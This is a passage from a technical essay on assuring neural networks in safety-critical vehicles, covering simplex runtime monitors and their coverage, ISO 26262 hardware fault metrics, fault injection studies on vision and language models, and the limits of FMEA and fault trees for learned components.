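With 10⁻³ dangerous failures per hour and 99 percent coverage, R is 10⁻⁵ per hour. But coverage is rarely the same for every failure. Suppose that a tenth of the failures involve people who suddenly step into the road, and that the monitor catches only half of these in time (invented figures):

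| Person missed by the network | Share of failures | Coverage | Remaining failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already in the car's path | 90% | 99% | 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Steps out suddenly | 10% | 50% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| All | 100% | 94.1% | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ |

The monitor now reduces dangerous failures by a factor of 17, not 100. Even perfect coverage of people already in the path would lower the total only to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, so further work on the monitor should focus on people who step into the path.

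The formula still assumes that the fallback always works and that false alarms do no harm. Without these assumptions it becomes

R = λ[(1 − c) + c·q] + a·h

where q is the probability that the fallback fails when the monitor calls on it, a is the rate of false alarms, and h is the probability that a false alarm causes an accident. If the fallback fails once in 1,000 calls, it adds only 0.09 × 10⁻⁵. If the monitor brakes needlessly once in 100 hours, and one needless stop in 1,000 leads to a rear-end collision, false alarms add 10⁻⁵. The total is then about 7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Adding the terms treats a rear-end collision as being as bad as hitting a pedestrian, so engineers may prefer to keep a separate budget for each hazard.

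False alarms also limit how sensitive the monitor can be. If its designers lower the alarm threshold until the monitor brakes needlessly once in 10 hours, false alarms alone cause 10⁻⁴ accidents per hour. That is more than the 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour that perfect coverage could prevent.

The monitor can also break without anyone noticing, since it does nothing visible most of the time. Suppose it breaks at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and nobody checks it during the car's 10,000 hours of driving. On average it will be broken for about 5 percent of that time, which adds nearly 5 × 10⁻⁵ to the remaining rate. A self-test at every start removes almost all of this increase.

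To show 99 percent coverage with 95 percent confidence, engineers need about 300 dangerous network failures, all caught in time. At 10⁻³ failures per hour, collecting these takes about 300,000 hours of driving. By the rule of three, showing directly that the whole car stays below 10⁻⁵ failures per hour also takes 300,000 hours. The monitor therefore saves no testing unless engineers can produce failures artificially or prove that the monitor catches them. Artificial failures are quicker to collect, but the less they resemble real ones, the less reliable the measured coverage is.

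### A pendulum and a rover

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) implemented the pattern for two machines. In both, a hypervisor (a program that divides one computer into isolated parts) separates the neural network from the monitor and the fallback. This supports the third claim, because a crash or cyber-attack on the neural network's side should not reach the monitor or the fallback.

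The first machine is an inverted pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm to balance a pole at its end. A small neural network does the balancing, and a conventional controller is the fallback. The monitor combines the two angles and their rates of change, written together as x, into an instability index:

index = xᵀPx

Nesti and colleagues chose the matrix P so that the fallback should be able to recover from any state with an index below 1. The monitor switches to the fallback when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the network once the index drops below 0.1. The gap prevents the two controllers from alternating rapidly. When someone pushed the pendulum, the network drove it towards instability, and the fallback brought it back.

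This monitor doesn't need to identify the cause of a network failure, because a bad weight, an unfamiliar state and an attack all show up in the same four measurements. It also checks that the network's output is fresh, so that it can respond when the output is late. Output could realistically be late, since the longest of 10,000 measured round trips took 3.976 milliseconds and the control period is 4 milliseconds.

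However, the proof has a gap because one bad command could carry the pendulum past the recoverable region before the next check. The monitor should therefore test the predicted next state instead of the present one. Nesti and colleagues left out this prediction because computing time was limited and their estimate of the region was cautious. They simulated states at the edge of the region with the model's parameters varied by 5 percent, and the fallback recovered from every one, but they accept that such sampling gives no absolute guarantee.

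The second machine is a rover that drives along a corridor. Its monitor reduces the lidar data to three distances, one ahead and one to each side, and defines three zones around the rover. The monitor limits the speed to 1.5 m/s for an obstacle in the outer zone and 1 m/s for one in the middle zone, and for one in the inner zone it stops the rover until a person restarts it. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds, the time between two lidar readings.

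The engineers tested the front zones at the rover's top speed of about 3 m/s. They made the side zones smaller because the corridor is only two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many needless stops. They defend the smaller zones partly on the grounds that the network never commands more than 1 m/s, but this makes the safety of the sides depend on how the untrusted network behaves. In a simulated attack, they doubled the network's speed command to 2 m/s. The zones slowed the rover and it finished the course, but that was only one run. A speed limit on the protected side of the computer would support the argument better.

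The two machines show that the pattern works in practice, but Nesti and colleagues report no failure rate or coverage, so nobody can put their results into the formula.

### A monitor for a battery

Skoglund and colleagues applied the pattern to a network that estimates how much charge is left in an electric car's battery. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery. The battery can then overheat and, in extreme cases, go into thermal runaway, a self-sustaining rise in temperature. A simple monitor reads the voltage and temperature and blocks the estimate when the battery approaches this state.

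The pattern works here because the monitor only has to detect a dangerous battery, which is much easier than estimating the true charge. But the monitor handles only some of the failure modes. When Skoglund and colleagues assigned the usual safety measures for sensors to either the monitor or the network, the network still had to handle several problems, including an estimate that sticks at a plausible value or oscillates. They warn about this sharing of responsibility.

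Skoglund and colleagues also tested how the network responds to faulty inputs by fixing one bit at a time at 0 or 1 in the voltage, current and temperature values. Some faults made the estimate markedly wrong, and voltage faults caused the largest errors. If the monitor reads the same voltage sensor as the network, one fault could affect both, so giving the monitor its own sensor would help. The researchers conclude that the monitor needs to detect such faults but leave measuring its effectiveness to future work, so their experiments provide information about λ but not c.

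### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, did measure how well monitors work. Their network finds the runway in images from an aircraft that is about to land. They sort monitors into three types according to what each looks for, and built a simple one of each type:

- Their operational design domain monitor compares the aircraft's position and angles with the limits of a normal approach.
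- Their out-of-distribution monitor, a novelty detector, checks each image's brightness, saturation, amount of edges and entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are).
- An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for signs that the network itself is failing. Theirs compares the network's internal numbers with those recorded during correct detections.

They tested all three on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training. The network was wrong on 20.2 percent of the images, by a strict standard under which a badly placed box counts as an error. Dario and colleagues report each result as a share of all images. The table converts their figures into coverage and false alarms:

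| Monitor | Wrong images rejected (coverage) | Correct images rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operational design domain | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Out of distribution | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Out of model scope | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three monitors complement each other, because together they catch nearly as many errors as the sum of what each catches alone. In the converted figures, however, the first two monitors reject images the network gets wrong hardly more often than images it gets right. All three together reject 41 percent of the images and remove 48 percent of the errors. Rejecting 41 percent of the images at random would remove 41 percent of the errors on average, so most of the apparent gain in safety comes from using the network less.

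This is a slightly unfair test of the first two monitors, which check for unsuitable conditions rather than errors. An aircraft outside the normal approach should not rely on the network, even when the network is right. But the coverage figure in the formula depends on how many errors the monitor catches, and catching 48 percent only about halves the rate of dangerous failures. These figures are also a useful comparison for the near-perfect detection scores that Pitale and colleagues assumed for their monitors in HySAFE-AI.

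Coverage also varied greatly with the conditions. Dario and colleagues altered the test images with noise, blur, fog and excess brightness at three levels of severity. With medium noise, the network was wrong on 60 percent of images, and the out-of-distribution monitor rejected every image, including those the network got right. With medium frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 39 percent, and the same monitor caught only about 16 percent of those errors. A coverage figure should therefore be stated for a particular operational profile, as a failure probability should.

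Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability of the monitored system is still too low for safety-critical use, and they call lost availability a major open challenge for all three types. Their results are for single images. An aircraft could handle an occasional rejection by waiting for the next image, but long runs of rejections are a bigger problem because the crew would have to land without the system.

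### The case for keeping AI out of the safety function

Winther and Fredriksen would avoid much of this difficulty by giving the AI no safety task. They distinguish between making AI safe and using AI safely. For example, a car's adaptive cruise control can use AI to drive more smoothly, while a separate function prevents collisions using lidar or radar and simple rules. If the AI controls the car badly, the collision function stops the car. This annoys the passengers, but it is a reliability problem instead of a safety problem, and engineers need much less evidence to accept a reliability risk.

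An independent safety function avoids the limits of testing and code review. Without one, the network itself must be safe, so it has to be simpler or more restricted, which reduces its performance. An independent safety function also lets the AI continue learning in operation, because the safety argument doesn't depend on what the AI has learned. Nuclear plants and railway signalling already use such separate safety layers.

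Braband and Schäbe (2022) reported in *Anwendung Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Bahntechnik für sicherheitsrelevante Anwendungen* that nobody had yet produced a safety case, or obtained approval, for an AI that makes a safety decision alone.

Winther and Fredriksen do not claim that the separation is always possible. They prefer systems that already have an independent safety function. Without one, the monitor and the old control program have to provide the safety themselves, and Winther and Fredriksen consider this workable only if the system changes slowly enough for the switch to happen in time. They also concede that AI is sometimes the only realistic option, as in autonomous driving.

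The main objection to their position concerns perception. Dario and colleagues point out that a conventional monitor needs another source of information about the world, and that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to neural networks. Researchers at safe.trAIn (2025), a project on driverless regional trains, likewise assume that only machine learning can currently detect obstacles. If they are right, the independent collision function would need its own neural network, and the engineers would again be comparing two learned channels.

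### Can a simple program check an object detector?

A simple program can often catch an object detector's false detections by checking each reported object. Missed objects are harder to catch because they don't appear in the detector's output.

*Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) illustrates the difference with a train that must recognise signals in a shunting yard. One safeguard accepts a detected signal only if the map shows a signal at that position, and the other checks the detection with a certificate checker. In simulations with 500 runs for each combination, both safeguards effectively removed false detections. But when the network missed a real signal, the train could still run past it, and the probability of a dangerous situation remained high.

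A monitor could also use the map to catch missed signals, by stopping the train whenever it reaches a known signal position and the network has not recognised a signal there. This simple rule could detect misses, but it would cause extra stops. The braking car cannot use the same method because pedestrians have no known positions.

CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* gives another, more optimistic railway example. It describes a study for the International Union of Railways in which a network searches camera images for a clear track. A conventional program then checks that the detected track has a plausible gauge and curvature and that its rails are parallel. According to the company, safety depends only on this program. That claim seems too strong for obstacles, because the geometry would still be plausible if the network drew two perfect rails through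 a person lying on the track.

To catch a missed pedestrian, the monitor has to sense the road for itself. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, present the best candidate so far for a simple way to do this. Their monitor groups lidar points by geometry, without a neural network. It doesn't try to recognise what an object is, only that something is there. An earlier analysis of the lidar program established that it will detect an obstacle of height y at distance x whenever

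y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the program's settings. This condition also determines how fast the car may drive. With the invented values k = 0.02 and b = 0.2 metres, the program is certain to detect a one-metre-tall child from 40 metres away, but a person lying in the road, 30 centimetres high, only from 5 metres. If the car takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 m/s², it can drive at up to 69 km/h and still stop for the child. To stop for the person on the ground, it must not exceed 19 km/h.

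The earlier version of this design, Perception Simplex, made the car stop for any obstacle that seemed close enough to be dangerous, including harmless ones in the next lane. Bansal and colleagues reduce these false alarms by letting the monitor use the learned lane detector. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane and ignores the rest. They compared the designs in a driving simulator by making the network ignore a stationary obstacle, with ten runs for each case:

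| Design | Collisions with an obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed with an obstacle in the next lane | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex with lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Lane information clearly made the monitor less disruptive. Ten runs without a collision are weak evidence of safety, because they are consistent with a collision rate of up to 26 percent. The safety claim therefore depends on the proof. In a separate test with another driving program, the monitor sent the planner the obstacle's location, and the car finished its route in 29 of 39 runs instead of just stopping.

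Bansal and colleagues allow a learned lane detector inside the monitor, though this seems to defeat the purpose of the pattern. They allow it only because no data pass between the lane detector and the obstacle detector. They prove that the monitor still protects the car if only the obstacle detector fails. They also prove that the monitor must not use any learned output that feeds the obstacle detector, since one fault could then disable both the detector and its check.

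When the lane detector and the obstacle detector fail together, Synergistic Simplex is less safe than Perception Simplex. As an invented example, suppose a lane error has a 10 percent chance of causing an unsafe command, a missed obstacle has a 50 percent chance, and a lane error has a 50 percent chance of misleading the monitor. Their formulas then put the chance of an unsafe command at 10 percent for Perception Simplex, 32.5 percent for Synergistic Simplex and 55 percent for the network alone. Bansal and colleagues reply that the guarantee never covered joint failures, and that a car with a faulty lane detector is unsafe anyway. Both points are fair, but how often the detectors fail together matters more than whether data pass between them, and heavy snow could easily affect both because they use the same sensor data.

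The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are either standing still or moving away from the car. Bansal and colleagues therefore consider it useful on motorways, where a barrier separates oncoming traffic, but it does not cover a person who walks into the road.

For the braking car, Winther and Fredriksen's position therefore holds for part of the task. If someone is standing in the road, the car doesn't need to know that the object is a person, and a simple lidar program can provide the safety function at a limited speed. The program can also detect a person waiting at the kerb, but a car that braked for everyone beside the road would be useless in a town. To brake only for those about to step out, the car has to recognise people and predict their movements, and no simple program is known to do that reliably.

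The network must then meet part of the safety requirement, so engineers have to give it a share of the allowed risk. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) propose reserving part of the allowed rate of dangerous random failures for the AI. Suppose missed pedestrians may cause at most 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, and the monitor has the 94.1 percent coverage from the earlier example. If the fallback never fails, the network may fail at most 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour. This is 17 times the rate allowed without a monitor, but almost 600 times lower than the 10⁻³ in the example.

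## How are faults in the hardware that runs the network counted?

The limit of 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour covers the network's mistakes on a working computer. The computer itself can also fail at random, and carmakers count these hardware failures separately under ISO 26262. The usual unit is the FIT ("failures in time"), which is one failure in a billion hours. The SIL 3 ceiling of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour is therefore 100 FIT.

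### From failure rates to three metrics

*Final specification for comparison of architecture* (Adler, Otten and colleagues, 2013) explains the calculation for the first edition of the standard. Engineers list each part's failure rate, the ways it can fail and the share of the rate due to each. They take the rates from industry handbooks, field statistics or expert judgement. *Characterizing and Improving the Resilience of Accelerators in Autonomous Robots* (2021) uses a rate of 20.49 FIT per megabit for memory on a 16-nanometre chip. At that rate, 3 megabytes of unprotected memory have about 500 FIT.

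The engineers then classify the faults by what they can do to the car:

| Class | Meaning | Example in the braking car |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Cannot cause the dangerous event | A bit flips in memory that no program uses |
| Single-point | Can cause the event alone, and the part has no safeguard | A weight changes in unprotected memory |
| Residual | Can cause the event alone, and the part's safeguard misses it | Several bits flip at once and the memory check still passes |
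| Detected | A safeguard catches it | The memory check finds a flipped bit |
| Latent | Harmful only together with another fault, and nobody notices it | The checking circuit itself is broken |

As with the monitor, a safeguard with diagnostic coverage c reduces a part's dangerous failure rate λ to a residual rate of λ(1 − c). Engineers call the completed table an FMEDA (failure mode, effects and diagnostic analysis) and calculate three metrics from it:

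single-point fault metric = 1 − Σ(λ_single-point + λ_residual) / Σλ

latent fault metric = 1 − Σλ_latent / Σ(λ − λ_single-point − λ_residual)

residual rate ≈ Σ(λ_single-point + λ_residual)

The sums cover all safety-related parts. The third metric is called the probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF) in the standard. For ASIL D, the highest level, ISO 26262 recommends at least 99 percent for the single-point fault metric and at least 90 percent for the latent fault metric. The residual rate must stay below 10 FIT for ASIL D, while ASIL B and C allow 100 FIT, according to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018).

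Suppose the accelerator, the chip that runs the pedestrian network, has a failure rate of 500 FIT. Any of its faults might stop the car from braking, and a safeguard catches 90 percent of them. The safeguard's checking circuit adds 20 FIT, and a self-test at every start finds 90 percent of its faults, so 2 FIT stay latent. These figures are invented. The last column assumes that only 2 percent of the accelerator's faults ever change an output that matters for safety:

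| Metric | ASIL D target | All faults count | Only 2% of faults count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | at least 99% | 90.4% | 99.8% |
| Latent fault metric | at least 90% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Residual rate | below 10 FIT | 50 FIT | 1 FIT |

The same chip misses two of the three targets by a wide margin in one column and meets all three in the other. Without the 2 percent figure, the safeguard would need about 99 percent coverage.

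The simple sum for the residual rate leaves out pairs of faults, but these hardly matter here. Adler and colleagues estimate how much is added by cases where the checking circuit has a latent fault and the accelerator then fails. They multiply the two fault rates by the car's operating life, taken as 5,000 hours, and get less than 0.005 FIT.

### May engineers count on masking?

Many flipped bits have no visible effect. The changed number may be one of thousands that the network adds up, or a later step may replace it with zero. Engineers call this masking, and it is the reason for the 2 percent in the example.

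Chip designers have long accounted for masking in conventional processors. *A Survey of fault models and fault tolerance methods* (2022) gives the usual formula, which multiplies the raw failure rate by the size of the circuit and by two factors below one. One factor covers faults that occur at a harmless moment, and the other covers faults that never reach the program's output. Extending this approach to neural networks seems natural.

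The main objection is that whether a fault is masked depends on the input. In the scheme Adler and colleagues describe, a fault is safe only if it can never violate the safety goal. A flipped weight that made no difference on 100 test images may still make the network miss a pedestrian in the next one.

This is especially important for faults that persist. A bit flipped during a calculation usually affects only one image, but a flipped bit in a weight remains until the computer reloads that weight. If the fault causes a wrong output for one image in 10,000, a test on 100 images will miss it 99 percent of the time. At 30 images a second, the car would produce about 11 wrong outputs an hour. *Characterizing and Improving the Resilience of Accelerators in Autonomous Robots* accounts for this by including the number of times the program runs before the chip reloads its data.

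Engineers also have to check that the safeguard catches critical faults. In the example, 10 FIT of the accelerator's faults are critical, and the safeguard misses 50 FIT of faults in total. If it catches 90 percent of the critical faults, 1 FIT of them remains, but if it catches mostly harmless faults, up to 10 FIT could remain and the design would miss the target. Engineers therefore have to calculate coverage from critical faults alone.

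Relying on masking seems reasonable for a network with fixed weights if engineers measure the masking on representative images and allow for persistent faults. They would have to measure it again after retraining, because the new weights may mask different faults. The 10 FIT limit covers every part that can violate the safety goal, so the accelerator can account for only part of it.

### Fault injection

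Engineers measure masking by fault injection, which means causing faults on purpose and comparing the results with those of a fault-free run. *Accelerating Transient Fault Injection Campaigns by using Dynamic HDL Slicing* (2020) reports that ISO 26262 highly recommends it for chip development. They can flip bits in a detailed simulation of the circuit, in the instructions of a real graphics processor, or directly in the numbers of the network. Three studies show the differences:

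| Level | What the engineers flip | Number of trials | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | One storage cell in one clock cycle | Over 2 million per application | A different top label for an image, or a change in speech recognition accuracy |
| Instruction | One bit in a register that an instruction reads | 3,000 to 5,000 per language model in most experiments | Any change in the output text, or a crash |
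| Network | One bit in a weight or an intermediate result | 10 per test question and setting | A wrong answer to the question |

Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues (2024) studied faults at the circuit level in *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied them at the instruction level in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, and Huang, Di and Li (2026) at the network level in *Not All Errors Are Equal*. Circuit simulation is the most faithful method, but it is very slow. Flipping numbers in the network is fast, but it leaves out faults in the circuits that control the calculation.

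The definition of a critical output is usually a bigger problem than the number of trials. If 60 of 3,000 injected faults are critical, the true share is probably between 1.5 and 2.5 percent, but changing the definition can shift the result by much more than that. For the braking car, a bounding box that moves by one pixel is harmless, so engineers should count only the faults that make the network miss someone for long enough to delay braking, or falsely detect someone for long enough to trigger it.

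### Vision networks

Early work focused on vision networks. In 2017, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* pointed out that a random change to a neuron's connection in a running network is a conventional fault in the underlying software. In 2019, *Efficient Error-Tolerant Quantized Neural Network Accelerators* used special hardware to speed up error injection, because precise coverage figures required so much computation.

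Tyagi and colleagues later tested four sizes of a commercial accelerator with two image classifiers and a speech recogniser. They gave the accelerator a share of the 10 FIT proportional to its area on a self-driving chip. For the smallest version, they state a share of 12 percent and a limit of 0.12 FIT. The 0.12 is probably a misprint, because their limit per calculation matches 1.2 FIT.

All four versions missed the ASIL D requirement, even though Tyagi and colleagues counted only faults that changed the final result and excluded those that were masked. They also left out crashes and assumed that the memory was protected.

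The error rate also varied between networks on the same chip. It was lowest for the smaller image classifier and highest for the speech recogniser, so a chip supplier that measures masking with one network cannot promise the same figure for another. A circuit's size did not predict its sensitivity either. The unit that controls the order of the calculations was the most sensitive, while a unit of almost the same size that applies simple functions to the results was much less sensitive.

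### Transformers and language models

More recent studies examine transformers, the network design behind most language models. Chai and colleagues injected faults into six small language models running on a graphics processor. A single fault crashed the program or changed the text in 21.7 percent of runs on average, and eight faults did so in 85.6 percent. Most of the single-fault problems were crashes. A crash is easier to handle than a silent error because a timer can detect the missing output and start the fallback.

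The most dangerous bit for silent errors is the top bit of the exponent, the part of a number that sets its order of magnitude. In one run, flipping it turned 0.2 into about 6.8 × 10³⁷. Flipping this bit silently changed the text in about 24 percent of trials on the GPT2 and Llama3.2 models, compared with about 1 percent or less for the lower bits that Chai and colleagues tested.

Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in 16-bit numbers. One model's accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions was 62.8 percent with a flip in the top exponent bit and 80.5 to 92.9 percent with flips in other bits. The model scored 84.0 percent without any fault, so the 92.9 percent figure probably reflects chance or a different selection of questions. The drop for the top exponent bit is still large enough to be convincing.

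This also helps to explain why the number format matters. Huang and colleagues rank the formats from most to least robust as quantised integers, float16, float32 and bfloat16:

| Format | Bits in total | Exponent bits | Largest effect of flipping the top exponent bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer | 8 | 0 | No exponent; a flip changes the number by at most half its range |
| float16 | 16 | 5 | Multiplies the number by about 65,000 |
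| float32 | 32 | 8 | Multiplies the number by about 3 × 10³⁸ |
| bfloat16 | 16 | 8 | Multiplies the number by about 3 × 10³⁸ |

A flip in the top exponent bit can do equal damage in float32 and bfloat16, but a random flip is twice as likely to hit the exponent in bfloat16 because both formats have eight exponent bits and bfloat16 has half as many bits in total.

Models with integer weights are also vulnerable to bit flips. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) injected random flips into a small language model with 8-bit weights. Most of the model's numbers are redundant, but the model still collapsed in some trials, and flipping a single bit could be enough to reproduce the collapse. For safety, these rare cases matter more than the average loss of accuracy.

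The studies agree less about which layers are most vulnerable. In tests by Huang and colleagues, faults did the most harm in the last three or four blocks of the network, where few later steps remain to correct them. But the difference was small. On one set of science questions, accuracy was 81.3 to 82.2 percent with faults in the earlier blocks and about 80.3 percent with faults in the last three. Chai and colleagues found that the first layer was the most sensitive in one Llama model, with an error rate near 30 percent. They counted any change in the text, while Huang and colleagues counted wrong answers, so the results do not directly contradict each other. An engineer who wants to protect only a network's sensitive layers should test that network to find them.

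Huang and colleagues found that the step most vulnerable to faults within a block was the one that compresses a long list of numbers into a shorter one. Faults there cut one model's accuracy on the yes-or-no questions from 84.0 to 76.8 percent. Chai and colleagues found that the most vulnerable step was the final one, which turns the network's internal numbers into scores for possible words.

Both studies measure what happens after a fault, but neither gives a FIT rate for a language model in use. To get one, engineers also need to know how often faults occur on their chip.

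### Protections and their costs

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each group of data bits. A common version uses 8 check bits for every 64 data bits, which takes 12.5 percent more memory. It corrects any single flipped bit in a group and detects any two. It does not protect against faults in the arithmetic circuits, which is why Tyagi and colleagues still found too many errors. *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters* (2025) adds a simple error check without extra memory, which is possible because some bits of a weight hardly affect accuracy.

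Range checks compare the network's intermediate results, called activations, with the values seen in normal operation. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) uses this method for vision networks. If normal activations never exceed 40, the check will catch 6.8 × 10³⁷ and can replace it with a harmless value, but it will miss a change from 3 to 5. The method therefore suits faults in the top exponent bit, but its coverage depends on how many smaller changes are dangerous.

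Duplicated computation means doing the same calculation twice and comparing the results. It can be expensive, so engineers often protect only the most sensitive parts. The table compares this with a cheaper check on matrix multiplications:

| Protection | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate nearly the whole accelerator (Tyagi and colleagues) | Meets the ASIL D requirement | About 100% more chip area |
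| Duplicate the most sensitive circuits and harden others (Tyagi and colleagues) | Meets the ASIL D requirement | 53% more chip area in the results, 38% in the abstract |
| Checksums on selected multiplications (Huang and colleagues) | Prevents 80 to 90% of the accuracy loss from faults | Checks on about 31% of the multiplication work |
| Generate the first word twice (Huang and colleagues) | Catches 82% of faults that reduce accuracy | 3.4% longer wait for the first word |

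Tyagi and colleagues assume that duplicating a circuit catches every fault in it, so the figures in the first two rows are calculated. Huang and colleagues estimated the extra computation checksums require by counting operations, and did not measure the delay.

The checksum compares two ways of calculating the column sums of a matrix product. For Y = AW, engineers can add up the columns of Y, or add up the columns of A and multiply the result by W. If the two answers differ, the calculation went wrong. But if a weight in W was already corrupt, it affects both answers equally and the check passes. Generating the first word twice has the same weakness, because both attempts use the same weights. These checks therefore work best with error-correcting memory.

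Huang and colleagues also tried using 8-bit integers in the most sensitive step. Accuracy on the yes-or-no questions rose from 79.4 to 81.7 percent when a fault occurred, but fell from 84.0 to 82.9 percent when none did. A chip rated at 500 FIT has one fault in 2 million hours on average, so for most safety functions, fewer wrong answers after a fault would not justify more wrong answers the rest of the time.

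*Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) instead trains transformers to cope with faults. It assumes that the arithmetic circuits discard part of a sum when they detect an error, and imitates this during training by setting random blocks of four numbers to zero. Engineers would again need to check that this training does not make the network perform worse on a working chip.

None of the measured coverage figures for language models reaches 99 percent. They are also shares of lost accuracy or of harmful trials, so engineers cannot use them directly as diagnostic coverage in an FMEDA. They would first need to repeat the injections and measure dangerous outputs.

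### Failures outside the count

The three metrics assume that faults occur at random. An attacker who can change memory would choose the most damaging bit, so a low FIT rate offers no protection against deliberate bit flips. The metrics also leave out systematic faults, such as a compiler error that gives every car the same wrong weights.

These metrics also leave out performance insufficiencies. A car's braking system with 100 percent on both fault metrics and a residual rate of 0 FIT would still fail to detect the person in the rain cape. The network in the monitor example failed dangerously 10⁻³ times per hour, or a million FIT, without any hardware fault.

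## How far can the analysis reach inside the network?

If a network fails dangerously 10⁻³ times per hour on faultless hardware, engineers have good reason to look for the cause inside it. In a conventional design, they would work through the parts with an FMEA or a fault tree. Both methods need a boundary around each part, a specification at every interface, and a path from cause to effect that someone can follow.

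A radar unit has a clear boundary, a specified function and failures whose effects can be traced. It sits in a housing with one plug, and its data sheet specifies that it measures the distance to the nearest obstacle to within, say, half a metre. If the receiver breaks, no distance reaches the planner and the car does not brake. A block of layers in the middle of a network has only the boundary, since engineers can point to the lines of code where it starts and ends. Nobody wrote a specification for its output numbers, so an engineer who compares two different outputs cannot tell which is faulty and has no fault to trace.

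### Three objections to the classical methods

Pitale and colleagues give three reasons why FMEA and fault trees are "fundamentally limited" for networks, before adapting both methods in HySAFE-AI.

One objection to the classical methods is that they use discrete states, such as working or broken, while a network computes with continuous numbers, where a failure appears as a statistical deviation. Safety engineers already handle continuous quantities such as brake pressure by setting a tolerance that separates working from broken, and they can do the same at a network's output. In the braking simulations by Czarnecki and Kuwajima, collisions began at 24 missed frames in a row, which gives a usable border between harmless and dangerous. Inside the network, nobody knows the tolerance. If an internal number is 0.8 instead of 0.6, this may change nothing, or it may make the network miss a pedestrian.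 The objection is therefore right about the inside of the network, but because the specification is missing, not because the numbers are continuous.

Pitale and colleagues also argue that the methods assume traceable causes and effects, and that these do not exist where millions of parameters interact. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a network with fixed weights is a calculation that engineers can repeat, changing one internal number to see how the output changes. They lack a short description of the result in terms of people, roads and weather. The fault tree in HySAFE-AI even has branches for errors in the latent representation, which make sense only if someone can trace the effects of such errors. The objection is still the most serious of the three. A fault tree can end at "network misses the person" with a measured probability, much as it can end at "chip fails", but it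 then does not show what to change in the network.

The remaining objection is that classical methods assume stable behaviour, whereas a network's behaviour depends on the sequence of inputs and on the surroundings. This seems weak. A conventional tracker also gives different outputs for the same frame depending on earlier frames, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima handle this by analysing patterns of errors over time. Dependence on the surroundings is why a failure probability needs an operational profile. The objection is stronger when the network itself changes. One remedy in HySAFE-AI is to keep updating the model over the air, and after each update the old FMEA no longer describes the network in the car.

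### Passing guarantees from part to part

Czarnecki and Kuwajima locate the limit more exactly. Their backward reasoning from a collision to missed frames is a form of assume-guarantee reasoning, in which engineers check each part separately and then check that the parts fit together. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) states the simplest version of the rule: if one part has property P whenever assumption A holds, and the rest of the system guarantees A, then the whole system has property P.

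For a car that approaches a stopped vehicle, P could be "no collision because of interrupted braking", and A could be "the tracker loses the vehicle in fewer than 19 of 150 frames". Engineers can check whether the planner satisfies P when A holds without using a camera, and whether the tracker satisfies A without using a car. According to the 2018 paper, the main difficulty is finding suitable assumptions. One way to find them is to work backwards from the collision. Engineers can only test the detector, so the chain of guarantees ends there.

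The reasoning depends on an interface whose contents an engineer can describe. Suppose the planner receives 4,000 internal numbers from an encoder instead of a distance. The engineer would have to complete the sentence "the car brakes in time as long as the 4,000 numbers satisfy...", and nobody knows how to do that. According to Czarnecki and Kuwajima, the method therefore also can't be applied to recent designs that look modular on a diagram but pass latent representations between their modules. A decoder can recover only some of the information in these representations in readable form, and the rest may still influence the planner. The method does work for end-to-end trainable designs that combine networks with trainable versions of classical algorithms.

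A readable interface is not always enough, though. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that perception can be checked against a true answer, while prediction and planning cannot. If a car at a junction might turn or go straight on, forecasting that it will go straight on is not an error in the way that failing to detect the car is. The guarantee has to be something like "the forecast includes every likely manoeuvre", which is harder to test than a guarantee about distance.

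*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes building future systems around such guarantees, with explicit contracts between the networks and the conventional programs that use their outputs. Engineers could then state properties that relate a network's output to what the next part does with it. Because the paper is a research agenda, it supports the choice of interfaces but does not yet show that the approach works for a whole car.

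### One driving task, two designs

Analysing the approach to the stopped vehicle is very different when one network does the whole job. Czarnecki and Kuwajima analysed a modular design, a chain of detector, tracker and planner. In an end-to-end design like the reference model in HySAFE-AI, the planner works from the network's internal features.

| Analyst's question | Built from modules | Built end to end |
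|---|---|---|
| What reaches the planner? | Distance to the vehicle ahead and the car's own speed | Features with no assigned meaning |
| What is an error at this point? | The tracker reports no vehicle although one is there | Nobody has defined one |
| What can engineers test alone? | The detector on recorded images, the planner on invented detections | The whole model, in a simulator or on the road |
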